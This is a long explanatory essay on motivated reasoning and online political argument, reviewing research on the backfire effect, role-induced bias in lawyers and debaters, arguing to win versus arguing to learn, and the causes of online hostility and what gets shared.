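If people refute whatever they dislike, an argument against their view might make them more sure of it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that when some readers whose side had backed the invasion of Iraq saw a correction saying the country had no stockpiles of banned weapons, they became more confident that it did. This became known as the *backfire effect*. It seemed to fit what the Stanford students had said about themselves in 1979, and it gave people an excuse to avoid arguments.

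Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for it on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in 2019 that corrections generally moved people towards the facts, even when the facts were unwelcome. They could reproduce the Iraq result with the original question, but not with a simpler one.

The 1979 result has a different problem because every student saw both studies, so there was no comparison group that saw only one or neither. The students also estimated how much their own views had changed, and those estimates may not match the actual change. Guess and Coppock note that no replication has found the two sides moving apart when researchers measured people's views before and after. In their own larger experiment, they randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters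 and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence they saw.

Even the original figures contain a hint of this. After reading only the card with the result, both supporters and opponents reported shifting towards belief in deterrence if the study had found it, and away from it if the study hadn't. They reported moving apart only after reading the details and criticisms, which gave them material to argue with.

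People in the 2014 experiment rated an unwelcome study as poor but still moved towards its conclusion. Ann did the same when she marked the source down from 50% to 17% but still lost 15 points of confidence in the claim. A commenter who calls an article rubbish may likewise have been persuaded a little by it.

People sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that this was infrequent. They counted a shift from a moderate view to an extreme one as genuine polarization, but not a shift from no view to a moderate one.

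### Whether cleverer people do better

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues suggested that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse. They gave about 1,100 American adults a small table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The 223 stands out, but 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, so the cream seems to do harm. In another version, the same numbers described whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

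People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, as expected. On the gun question they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan proposed that everyone is tempted by the easy but wrong reading of the data, and that people with the skill to see past it use that skill when the easy reading conflicts with their politics.

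The finding that more numerate people are more biased hasn't replicated well. Emil Persson and colleagues did not find this effect in a preregistered replication published in 2021, and neither did Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand in a large sample of Americans in 2023.

*Mind over Bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a British study, supports the same conclusion. It had 504 people rate 4,963 news messages and tested how readily they question the first answer that comes to mind. A standard question of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10p, but the answer is 5p. The participants favoured congenial messages on both political and non-political topics. The links between this bias and mental control were probably small, though on political topics more reflective people were more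 likely to be less biased than more biased. The results for the ability to suppress an impulse were inconclusive. So there is little evidence that thinking harder makes people more partisan, and not much more that it makes them less so.

People's goals seem to matter more than their intelligence. Hutmacher and colleagues report that paying people for correct answers, or reminding them to be accurate, reduces the bias to some degree. In Tetlock's experiments, people were less biased when they knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgement. Telling them after they had read the evidence, but before they answered, made no difference.

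## What arguing for a side does to the arguer

A person who has to argue for a conclusion acquires a directional goal, even if they had no view on the matter before. *Self-persuasion* means coming to believe a position because one has had to argue for it. Researchers can avoid the problem of Ann and Ben, whose different priors made them look biased, by assigning sides with a coin toss. The two groups then start with the same beliefs on average, and the toss is no evidence about who is right, so any gap that opens between their beliefs afterwards comes from having been given a side.

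### A motorcyclist sues a driver

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this with a lawsuit over a traffic accident. They put people in pairs, one playing a motorcyclist who was suing for $100,000 and the other playing the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both knew the other had read them. They had half an hour to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in pretend legal fees, and if they never agreed, they had to accept the award of a judge who had seen the same material. Before bargaining, each person guessed the judge's award, with a small real bonus for getting close, and named a settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair.

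The experimenters varied when people learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the testimony, while others learned them only after reading it and making both judgements. People who already had a role as they read judged the case in its favour, and those pairs found it harder to settle. In earlier experiments, pairs with very different guesses had often failed to agree, but that may have been because stubborn people both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. Changing the order changed the guesses without changing the sort of people who made them, so it showed that the bias itself made a deal harder to reach. Autor (2006) explains the design in a set of lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, saying that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it.

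People acquire the bias quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students take part in a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case as a classroom exercise. He randomly assigned them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant, or act as judge, and afterwards asked who they thought would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges fell in between. Most of the students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less. In the last two classes, he reminded half of the students that he now wanted their opinion as neutral observers, but the reminder made no detectable difference.

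By then the argument was over and the students had nothing left to win, so "motivated" is a slightly awkward word for what was happening. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) instead favour the explanation that people fit the evidence into a coherent story while they have the role and keep that story when the role ends. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" for this reason. The motive may matter mostly at the start, when it determines which story people build.

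Warning people about the bias doesn't help much either. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), which used the same Texas case, reports that people who had heard about the bias expected the other party to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case worked better. Among business students who had already read the file in their roles, nine of the 26 pairs who made no list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who made one. The list also reduced the gap between the award plaintiffs expected from the judge and the one defendants expected, from about $21,800 to about $4,700. These groups were small, and when Stark and Milyavsky studied 468 law students, listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their view of a fair settlement.

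The list worked after the business students had finished reading, so they must have noticed the weak points, or at least been able to find them again, but they hadn't looked for them until somebody asked.

### Fifteen minutes with a motion

Law students are beginners and a mock lawsuit is a game, but competitive debaters regularly argue for sides they did not choose, and they badly want to win. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The organisers announce a motion, for example that remote work should remain the norm after the pandemic, and randomly assign teams to argue for or against it. Debaters then have fifteen minutes to prepare, without looking anything up.

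The researchers measured three things after those fifteen minutes and again after an hour of debate. Debaters gave the probability that certain factual statements, each helpful to one side, were true. For example, on a motion about freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement concerned how many British people thought the Schengen area did the UK more harm than good. Debaters also gave the probability that the side arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms, so that their opinion of their own talent would not affect the answer. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one whose work favoured one side of the motion. A scoring rule rewarded honest answers to the first two questions.

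At the start of the competition, before debaters had sides, those who would later argue for and against a motion held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion rated the facts that suited it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters arguing against it did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. There was no clear difference in charity money between the two sides before the debate, and only a very small one after it.

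An hour of debate didn't close the gaps. The factual gap was still about 5 points. The confidence gap went from 6.9 points to 7.9 at the online competitions, the only ones where Schwardmann and colleagues asked again about the other rooms. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. With samples this large, the study had a good chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, but it could have missed a smaller fall.

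The debaters did listen, since afterwards they could list 3.5 arguments for the other side on average, up from 2.8. Before the debates, a debater's general politics shifted their factual beliefs by 4.6 points towards the side that suited them. This was less than the shift from fifteen minutes of preparation, though debaters lean liberal and their range of politics was narrow. After the debates, the political gap was down to 1.4 points. Everyone had just spent an hour arguing for their assigned side, which for many meant arguing against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that a disagreement lasts when people keep having to argue for it. In the online competitions they asked the factual questions again on the second day, and about 80% of the gap remained.

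A larger prize for accuracy made little difference to the factual beliefs. The gap was 7.5 points when the researchers offered €5 and 8.1 when they offered €50. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5 with the larger prize, which could be chance or a real effect. Even with the €50 prize, self-persuasion cost a debater only about €2 on average, based on comparing debaters' chances of winning with those of the debates' judges, who answered the same questions without having a side. Someone about to speak in front of a judge could sensibly ignore that loss.

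Across the three measures, the average effect was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies the researchers collected. The comparison is rough, partly because the charity measure pulls the average down. The other two effects were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is closer to 30% of the laboratory figure. With an effect of that size, if we picked one debater from each side at random, the one arguing for the motion would be more favourable to it about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The laboratory figures may also be too high, since journals prefer striking results and experimenters choose topics on which people's views can move. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the motorcycle experiment in 2019, they found an effect about half the original size.

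The size of the factual gap also depends heavily on the topic. It was more than three times the average for a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and absent for a few motions. More experienced debaters showed less than half the factual gap of the others, but were just as overconfident about their side. The judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the confidence gap almost exactly and overestimated the factual gap by a third. So the bias occurs even though people in the debating world know about it.

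Part of the effect comes from the arguments debaters collect. After preparing, they could think of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. That is reasonable for someone about to make a speech, and the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people evolved to reason largely in order to persuade. The mistake is to forget how the list was made. If I spend fifteen minutes collecting reasons to close the main street and two minutes on reasons to keep it open, the longer list mostly reflects how I spent the time. The researchers estimate that the lopsided lists explain 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence, so much of the effect has some other source.

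### Why the order of evidence should not matter

The Texas experiment depended on when people learned their side. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, turned that idea into a general test for bias. The test relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone sees two independent pieces of evidence doesn't affect their final odds, because they multiply their starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece.

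That is also true when one piece changes the meaning of the other. Suppose Carol starts at 50% and hears the same source as Ann and Ben, which was equally likely to be always right or to answer by flipping a coin. If the source denies the claim, she drops to 25%. If she then learns that the source is always right, she goes to 0%, and if she learns that it flips a coin, she returns to 50%. Had she known from the beginning which kind it was, she would have ended in the same place, though her beliefs along the way would have been different.

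A biased reader can fail this test because of what gets through. Little and Nunnari suppose that people sometimes ignore or forget a piece of information, so that in effect

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ᵃ

where *a* is 1 if the person takes the information in and 0 if they don't. If a reader is likelier to take in what helps their side, they have to know their side at the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that Carol starts at even odds and reads one fact that favours a proposal by 2 to 1 and another that goes against it by 2 to 1. If she already knows that she must argue for the proposal, she takes in the welcome fact 90% of the time and the unwelcome one 70% of the time. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, as Little and Nunnari do, that multiplies her odds by about 1.15 and leaves her at roughly 53%. Somebody reading the same two facts in order to oppose the proposal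 ends at roughly 47%. If neither of them learns their side until afterwards, both stay at 50%, unless they go back and reread, which people rarely do.

The first of their two experiments was about party loyalty. They recruited 1,500 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and showed them six real ballot measures, including a Colorado proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting for several state offices. Each measure had supporters and opponents among politicians of both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure, with some seeing the politicians first and others the argument first. They said how likely they were to vote for the measure at the start and again at the end.

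People rated arguments that fitted their existing view about 10 points higher out of 100. Learning that their own party backed a measure, rather than the other party, raised their support by about 12 points, while reading an argument for it rather than against it raised their support by only about 5. These are familiar signs of bias, but a person who trusts their party's judgement would reasonably show them too. If the endorsement biased people's reading, it should have had more effect when they saw it first, because it could then influence how they read the argument. Its estimated effect was slightly smaller when it came first, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an order effect of much more than one point.

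In the second experiment, with another 1,500 people, Little and Nunnari removed the parties and had each participant write a case for or against three of the measures. They assigned the sides at random and offered a bonus if the researchers found a participant's case more persuasive than somebody else's. Everyone read four short pieces of information about each measure, but some learned their side before reading and others afterwards.

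This time it mattered when people learned their side. Among those who learned it after reading, people who argued for a measure were about 7 points more likely to vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew before reading, the gap was nearly 12 points. Both groups read the same kind of material and wrote the same kind of essay, so if participants were only agreeing with their own essays to please the researchers, the gap should have been the same in both. Most of the gap was there even for people who read with no side in mind, so writing the case must have persuaded them, and knowing the side while reading added the rest.

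It is less clear why knowing their side early had this effect. Little and Nunnari asked for people's views after each piece of information, and the views of those who knew they would argue for a measure gradually diverged from those of people who knew they would argue against it. This divergence accounts for about half of the order effect. People were also more likely to use a helpful fact in their essay if they knew it would be helpful when they read it. The researchers devised both analyses after seeing the main results, so they are only suggestive. In a memory quiz at the end, people who had known their side early were only slightly better at remembering helpful facts, and the difference could have been due to chance. These results fit selective attention better than selective forgetting, as do the business students who could list the weaknesses in their case when asked.

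Together, the two experiments are good evidence that arguing biases people more than a party label does, though the comparison is imperfect. These were separate studies, so people weren't randomly assigned to argue or only judge, and they read a single argument in the first study but four facts in the second. The ballot measures were also fairly obscure, because the study needed ones with politicians of both parties on both sides. Few people would mind learning that their party was wrong about ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Thaler's participants distrusted unwelcome messages about crime and climate change without having to argue for anything, probably because they cared about those subjects. So party loyalty seems to bias people only on subjects they care about, while having to argue biases them on other subjects too.

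### Politicians, activists and people who post a lot

Most research on biased political beliefs is about voters. Little and Nunnari suggest that researchers should focus more on people who argue for a living, such as politicians, their staff and activists. A voter gains little from believing that a ballot measure is good, while a campaigner spends every working day reading with a side in mind and making the case for it. Schwardmann and colleagues make a similar conjecture about sellers. They cite evidence that financial advisers put their own money into the poorly performing funds they earn commission on. This is hard to explain if the advisers are only lying to their customers.

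The suggestion is plausible, but neither team ran its experiment on politicians. Politicians mostly choose their side, so a minister who believes in her policy may have believed in it before she took office. Spamann raises the same difficulty about a study of practising lawyers, who tend to overrate their clients' chances but may also choose clients they believe in. There is also some evidence against the suggestion. The most experienced debaters persuaded themselves less about facts, and people who know a subject well have firmer beliefs, which are harder for an essay to shift. But debaters draw a new side at random in every round, while a party spokesman keeps the same one.

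For online discussion, the useful distinction is probably between people who read a thread and people who post in it. A resident who writes forty comments against closing the main street has repeatedly done what Little and Nunnari's participants did, and she reads each new traffic report knowing which side she needs it to support. Her position is worse in one respect, because she chose her side and every comment pushes her further in the direction she already leaned. The participants got their sides at random, so they argued against their own leanings about half the time. Little and Nunnari suspect that arguing for a preferred side would bring out the partisan bias they couldn't find in their first experiment. As a remedy, they suggest getting people to argue against what they believe.

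### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

All of these people were *arguing to win*, which means trying to beat the other person with no interest in changing one's own mind. *Arguing to learn* means trying to find out more about the question and reach a more accurate answer. A lawyer in court argues to win, while a judge should be arguing to learn, often with the same arguments. An experiment by three psychologists and a philosopher shows why this distinction isn't enough to conclude that we should be friendlier.

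In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2015) paired people online who disagreed about subjects such as abortion and gun rights. Each pair had three four-minute chats in a private room with a moderator. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that they should outperform their partner, and told others that it was highly cooperative and that they should learn as much as they could from their partner. After each chat, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that, since people hold opposite views on the issue, "at least one side must be wrong".

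People's belief that the question under discussion had one right answer averaged 4.24 after the competitive chats and 3.39 after the cooperative ones. Fisher and colleagues also asked a hundred people who hadn't chatted with anybody, and their average was 4.44. So cooperating made people less inclined to think there was one right answer, while competing left them about where they would have been anyway.

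The team repeated the comparison in several ways to rule out other explanations:

| What participants did | Competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted with somebody who disagreed | 4.24 | 3.39 |
| Wrote essays for an exchange that never took place | 4.76 | 4.33 |
| The same, but rated whether there is "an objectively true answer" | 5.33 | 4.85 |
| The same as the second row, but with anonymous ratings | 4.65 | 4.08 |

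The second row shows that merely expecting a cooperative exchange was enough to produce the effect. The third addresses the worry that polite people simply won't tell a partner they are wrong. In another experiment, answering questions as their opponent would did not change people's ratings, so the effect doesn't seem to come from seeing the other person's point of view. The effects are modest, and smaller without a live conversation.

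In *The Tribalism of Truth*, published in Scientific American, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2018) wrote that arguing to win strengthens our feeling that a question has only one correct answer. Their own baseline, people who hadn't chatted, doesn't support that half of their claim. They could reply that people already approach these subjects combatively, and the baseline group did give higher ratings to the subjects people expected to quarrel over. But this is weak evidence because the comparison covers only about ten subjects.

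Whether the cooperative shift is an improvement depends on the question. If two people disagree about whether closing the main street reduced accidents, at least one of them is wrong, and if a conversation leaves them doubting that, they understand the subject less well than before. People who think there is no right answer have no reason to keep looking for one. The shift may be a sign of progress when the question is whether the street should stay closed. One person talks about children on bicycles and the other about bread deliveries, and they may come to see that both are right about the facts and differ over how much each fact matters. John Stuart Mill thought that in most of the great controversies of social philosophy both sides were right in what they affirmed and wrong in what they denied. But somebody who follows Mill still believes there is a correct answer that neither side has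 found yet.

The experiment can't show which of these happened, because the researchers measured what people thought about truth, not whether they learned anything. The instructions also asked the cooperative pairs to learn from each other, which people can do by finding out what the other person believes without asking whether it is true, as interviewers often do. Two people trying to settle a question together would have to be willing to say "I don't think that's true", and a very cooperative chat may discourage that. People on a forum could therefore easily be very friendly while doing little to seek the truth.

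Fisher and colleagues avoid claiming that arguing to learn is always better. Treating a fringe view as an equal partner in a friendly conversation can give it more credit than the evidence warrants. An opponent who wants to win will also look for weak points in a case that a sympathetic listener might let pass. In an unpublished 2012 manuscript, Fisher and Frank Keil reported that people who argued to win sought out better-informed opponents and produced better arguments.

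The same manuscript reports that people lean towards arguing to learn in private and towards arguing to win in public. This finding hasn't been published in a journal, so it deserves less weight than the chat results, which came from private rooms with only a moderator watching. If it is right, two neighbours who could have sorted out the delivery problem by private message will do worse in the comments under the council's announcement, because the public setting will already have inclined them towards arguing to win.

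## Status, audiences and hostility in online discussion

Two neighbours arguing by private message each have one person to persuade, but if they argue in the comments under the council's announcement, hundreds of others may read along without replying. That audience gives them reasons to comment that have little to do with whether the main street should close. A false comment can work as well as a true one for showing allies that the writer is loyal, earning her a reputation as someone not to cross, or embarrassing a rival so badly that he stops posting.

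A bad argument can be better proof of loyalty than a good one. People *signal* when they act to reveal a fact about themselves. Alexander (2015), in *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics*, a New Statesman reprint of his 2014 blog post "The Toxoplasma of Rage", explains this with spectacles and diamonds. Expensive spectacles are a poor way to show off wealth, because the wearer may need them. Nobody needs a large diamond, so a person who buys one must have money to spare.

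Bayes' rule shows why the same goes for arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of committed supporters of the closure would share a sound accident figure, and so would 60% of neutral residents. Seeing someone share it multiplies the odds that she is a committed supporter by only 1.5. Suppose also that 30% of committed supporters would share a claim that the closure will double every shop's takings, but only 1% of neutral residents would, because they can see it is silly. Seeing someone share that claim multiplies the odds by 30, so readers who want to know who is on their side learn far more from it. Outsiders will laugh at whoever posts it, but a person who cares more about her friends' trust may post it anyway.

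An audience can also make people more careful, as it did for Tetlock's jurors, but this works best when people don't know what their listeners think. Tetlock also found that people who knew a listener's opinion tended to shift what they said towards it. Someone who posts in a group called Save Our High Street knows what the readers think, so they may do the same.

### Hostile threads and one-sided threads

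Researchers have studied the tone of online politics far more than its reasoning. Tone is a poor guide to reasoning because a critic can be rude and still be right, and a thread can present only one side even when everyone in it is kind.

Hostility and one-sided argument may often go together, since a person who can't bear to lose an argument has a reason to be rude and to defend weak points. But that is a guess until somebody measures both in the same people. The best-known studies of online hostility didn't measure whether participants conceded points.

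### Why online politics seems nastier

Political discussion seems more hostile online than face to face. In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) asked Americans and Danes how aggressive, uncivil and hostile they found political discussions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans rated online discussions 0.57 on average and face-to-face ones 0.38. Danes rated them 0.65 and 0.34.

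Online discussion might make otherwise pleasant people hostile, attract people who were already hostile, or only make hostile people more visible. The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the medium changes people, slower replies or real names might calm almost anyone. If it gives a few aggressive people a large audience, it makes more sense to limit how far their comments spread.

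According to the *mismatch hypothesis*, human psychology suits conversation with people we can see and will meet again, and works poorly without faces, voices and reputations. Offline, the average person knows about 150 people and discusses politics with about nine of them. Bor and Petersen tested three predictions of the hypothesis in eight studies with 8,434 participants: people become more hostile online, hostile people prefer to discuss politics online, and readers see more hostility in a message online than they would offline.

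Surveys in the United States and Denmark found almost no sign that people become more hostile online. Respondents reported how often they made political comments that others could take as offensive or threatening, both online and face to face. The averages were nearly identical, at 0.07 in both settings in the first American survey, and 0.06 online and 0.07 offline in Denmark. People who were more hostile online also tended to be more hostile offline, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.89 across four surveys.

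Those surveys asked mostly about serious misbehaviour, and about two thirds of respondents in the first American survey and the Danish one denied any. In a fourth survey, Bor and Petersen therefore used a longer list of behaviours, from mocking opponents to harassing them. Only about a fifth of respondents denied everything on the list, and the online and offline averages were again equal, at 0.17.

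Hostile people stood out for *status-driven risk taking*, a willingness to run great risks for money, power or prestige. People who score high on it agree that they would risk their life for a good chance of finding buried treasure, or would enjoy being famous and powerful despite a high risk of assassination. In the first American survey, people at the top of this scale scored 0.29 higher on hostility than people at the bottom, both online and face to face, after the researchers adjusted for age, income, party and other factors. *The internet does not turn people into trolls*, Aarhus University's press release on the research, describes such people as craving recognition and acting aggressively to avoid losing a discussion, so in the last section's terms they argue to win both online and offline.

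Bor and Petersen concluded that this hostility is a deliberate strategy, but their evidence for that conclusion is weaker. They asked 1,640 people to reply to a Facebook post about immigration and match its tone. The replies were on average 11 points out of 100 less hostile than the post, and status-seekers overshot no more than anyone else. This shows that status-seekers can recognise a tone and control their own when asked to, but not that they choose their tone deliberately the rest of the time. In an online appendix, Bor and Petersen report that difficulty managing one's emotions predicted online hostility about as well as status-seeking did in both American surveys that measured it, while status-seeking was clearly the stronger predictor in Denmark. Some hostile people may simply lose their temper, and they seem to do so offline too.

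The prediction about readers also failed. Bor and Petersen showed 1,317 Americans four angry comments and asked them to imagine encountering each one at a dinner party, at a town hall meeting, in a private chat group or on a public forum. People found the comments no more offensive online. But this was an odd test of the prediction, because everyone read the same written words, even when imagining a dinner party. Nobody had the smile or tone of voice whose absence online is supposed to make comments seem more offensive.

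In a more natural test in 2023, William Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing their recent political posts, and asked other people to judge the outrage from the posts alone. The judges overestimated it, especially those who used social media a lot to learn about politics. So readers probably misjudge anger in writing, though the study did not compare writing with speech.

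### More witnesses to the same behaviour

If people behave much the same online and offline, online discussions might feel different because we see more of other people's behaviour there. Bor and Petersen call this the *connectivity hypothesis*. A few people hear an insult in a bar, but thousands may read one posted under a news story, and it is still there next year. If so, we should see many more attacks on strangers online than offline, but not many more on ourselves or our friends, since we would usually know about those anyway.

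They asked the Danes and one of the American samples how often they saw each kind of attack. These averages, worked out from the regression in their appendix, run from 0 for "never" to 1 for "several times a day":

| Who came under attack | Denmark, face to face | Denmark, online | US, face to face | US, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Friends | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
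| The respondent | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The Danish figures fit the prediction well. The American figures point the same way, but the online increase for strangers is small for an effect meant to explain why Americans rated online discussions so much worse. Bor and Petersen call this initial evidence, which seems right.

The surveys don't rule out that the medium makes people a little more hostile. In the first American survey, people talked about politics less often online than face to face (0.18 against 0.25), as did the Danes (0.19 against 0.26). If they were hostile equally often in both places, then a larger share of their online conversations turned hostile. However, the answers run from "never" to "several times a day" in uneven steps, so we can't turn them into rates, and in the fourth survey people talked about politics almost equally often in both places.

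The evidence so far relies on people admitting to bad behaviour. Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen, in *The offline roots of online hostility*, avoided this problem by linking Danish Twitter users' posts to government records. Users with more criminal convictions were more hostile, which fits the idea that some people are aggressive everywhere. But users who had done better at school or came from better-off families were also more hostile on average, apparently because they took more interest in politics.

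In a much larger survey, published in Nature Human Behaviour in April 2026 as *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues questioned 15,202 people in 30 countries on six continents. In every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline, and they scored higher on status-seeking. People in less democratic and less economically equal countries encountered more hostility online. An exploratory analysis suggested that this is partly because less democratic countries have more status-seekers and young men, two groups that are more hostile on average.

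*Social media users tend to face more political hostility* (Dolan, 2026), a report for the news site PsyPost, describes how researchers checked their survey in follow-up experiments with 4,294 Americans. The results of a virtual dice game, meant to reveal whether people hide their bad behaviour, suggested that they had answered honestly. Reading a statement about the internet's toxicity led people to report slightly more attacks on themselves. People in democracies are more likely to see social media as a source of turmoil, so if this effect biased the comparison between countries, it probably made the difference look smaller than it is.

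The survey is strong evidence that the link between online and offline hostility extends beyond Denmark and the United States. It is weaker evidence about causes, since inequality may cause hostility, hostility may damage democratic institutions, or both. It provides no evidence about how people handled arguments.

### What remains when quieter people leave

A discussion can become more hostile when calmer members stop posting, even if nobody's views or tone change. In a town forum with 100 members, for example, ten might be furious about the main street and post ten comments a week each, while the other 90 post one each. The furious members then write 100 of the 190 weekly comments, or 53%. If half of the others get bored and stop, the furious members write 100 of 145, or 69%. A regular reader would wrongly think the town had grown angrier.

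There is some evidence that people low in status-seeking stay away from online political discussion. In Bor and Petersen's first American survey and their Danish one, these people talked about politics less online than offline, while those highest in status-seeking talked about it equally in both. As a result, the chance that an American's discussion partner was above the median in status-seeking was 52% face to face and 59% online. In Denmark, the figures were 56% and 62%. The finding did not replicate in the fourth survey, where the figures were 61% and 62%. That survey was done during the pandemic, which may have changed how people talked, or the effect may be small and unreliable.

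The quieter people may just dislike talking about politics online, whether or not it is hostile. They had hardly discussed politics with strangers or opponents in the first place, and the political talk they did less of online was with friends and people they agreed with. This doesn't quite fit the idea that hostility drives them out.

Surveys of partisan feeling provide the clearest evidence that the people who remain in online discussion are unrepresentative. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared two large national surveys of Americans. Between 2020 and 2024, the share who used no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among people aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30. Political posting on Facebook and Twitter fell at every level of affective polarization, measured as the gap between how warmly people felt towards Republicans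 and towards Democrats. But people with the widest gap still posted about politics most often, and on Twitter, by then called X, posting tilted further towards them.

The most frequent political posters on Twitter had strong feelings against the opposing party in both 2020 and 2024, although they were Democrats in 2020 and Republicans in 2024. Between those years, the balance of posts swung by about 50 points toward Republicans. Törnberg compared two snapshots and did not follow individuals, so he can't tell from them who left or why. He also measured feelings and frequency of posting, so a person with very strong feelings could still be polite and fair.

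Hostile users also post more and have more followers. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) linked survey answers to 9.25 million posts from 2019 to early 2021. A program scored each post by how close its words were in meaning to "political" and "hate". A user of average hostility posted about 420 times and had about 220 followers, while a user 1.5 standard deviations above average posted about 900 times and had about 370 followers. If every post reached every follower, the more hostile user's posts would appear in other people's feeds about 3.6 times as often.

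The more hostile users tended to be more interested in politics and to know more about it, even after the researchers accounted for the share of each user's posts that were political. A rude commenter may well know the subject better than the polite person who gave up on the thread. But in Taber and Lodge's experiments, the people with firm opinions and the most political knowledge worked hardest to find fault with the other side. The program scored vocabulary, not reasoning, so its results don't show whether the hostile users reasoned well or mainly used their knowledge to find fault. Its ratings also matched human judges' on only 74% of posts in a balanced test, where guessing would have scored 50%.

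### Why bad examples might travel furthest

Online discussion depends on what readers pass on as well as on who speaks. In "The Toxoplasma of Rage", Alexander argued that readers pass on the cases people can disagree about, and that a campaign therefore tends to become famous for its worst examples.

Alexander begins with two animal charities. PETA offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat, and many news sites condemned it. Vegan Outreach works in the same area and, according to Alexander, does excellent and responsible work, but hardly anyone has heard of it. Most people who learn how factory farms keep chickens are upset, so a sober report gets general agreement and no discussion, while a publicity stunt gets plenty of discussion, much of it from people who now dislike the cause. In Alexander's view, PETA isn't stupid, because it does what wins attention,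 even when that damages its reputation.

Signalling also favours doubtful cases. If everyone accepts that a case is an outrage, condemning it doesn't show whose side anyone is on. A doubtful case lets supporters prove their loyalty by believing it and opponents prove theirs by scoffing at it. Once a side has taken up such a case, its members have to defend it, and they begin treating arguments as soldiers.

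A site's design can speed this up. On Tumblr, users who wanted to answer a post had to republish it to their own followers with a comment underneath. In Alexander's example, someone writes that Doctor Who fans need protection from people who share kitten pictures. An offended kitten enthusiast reposts this with insults, which get back to the Doctor Who fans, who repost them in turn. Each side spreads the quarrel by condemning it, even if nobody intends to. Alexander thought that some quarrels need two hostile camps to reproduce, just as the parasite Toxoplasma, which passes between cats and rats, needs both.

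His evidence is a set of famous cases and the traffic on his own blog. A typical post about charity got about 2,000 views, and the posts most likely to start a fight got about 16,000. That fits his claim, but the posts differed in subject and probably in style, and his readers had chosen a blog known for argument. The famous cases, which include police killings and rape allegations, are weaker evidence. He picked them because they were famous and disputed, so they can't show how many undisputed cases became famous too.

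Uncontroversial causes can also spread, contrary to Alexander's claim that "only controversial things spread". In the summer of 2014, millions of people took part in the ice bucket challenge, filming themselves tipping iced water over their heads and nominating friends to do the same. They raised more than $100 million for research into ALS, a fatal nerve disease. But the challenge worked like the chain letters Alexander also discusses, because it told people to pass it on in front of an audience who would notice if they didn't.

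### What people share

Larger studies support part of his argument. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Posts about the opposing party got about twice as many shares as posts about the account's own party. Each extra word referring to the opposing side, such as a politician's name, raised the odds of a share by 67%. This effect was about 4.8 times as strong as that of negative emotional words, and appeared on both platforms and for both parties. Posts with more words about opponents also tended to get more "angry" reactions, while those with more words about their own side tended to get more "love" reactions.

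Rathje and colleagues counted words and did not directly measure hostility, one-sidedness or doubt. For example, "The opposition voted against the flood defences" contains a word about opponents but may be a plain and accurate report. Their result therefore shows that readers like to share posts about the other side, but not that they prefer weak cases, which is the distinctive part of Alexander's theory. The platforms' ranking also affects which posts people see and can share, and a later section covers an experiment that re-ranked X feeds.

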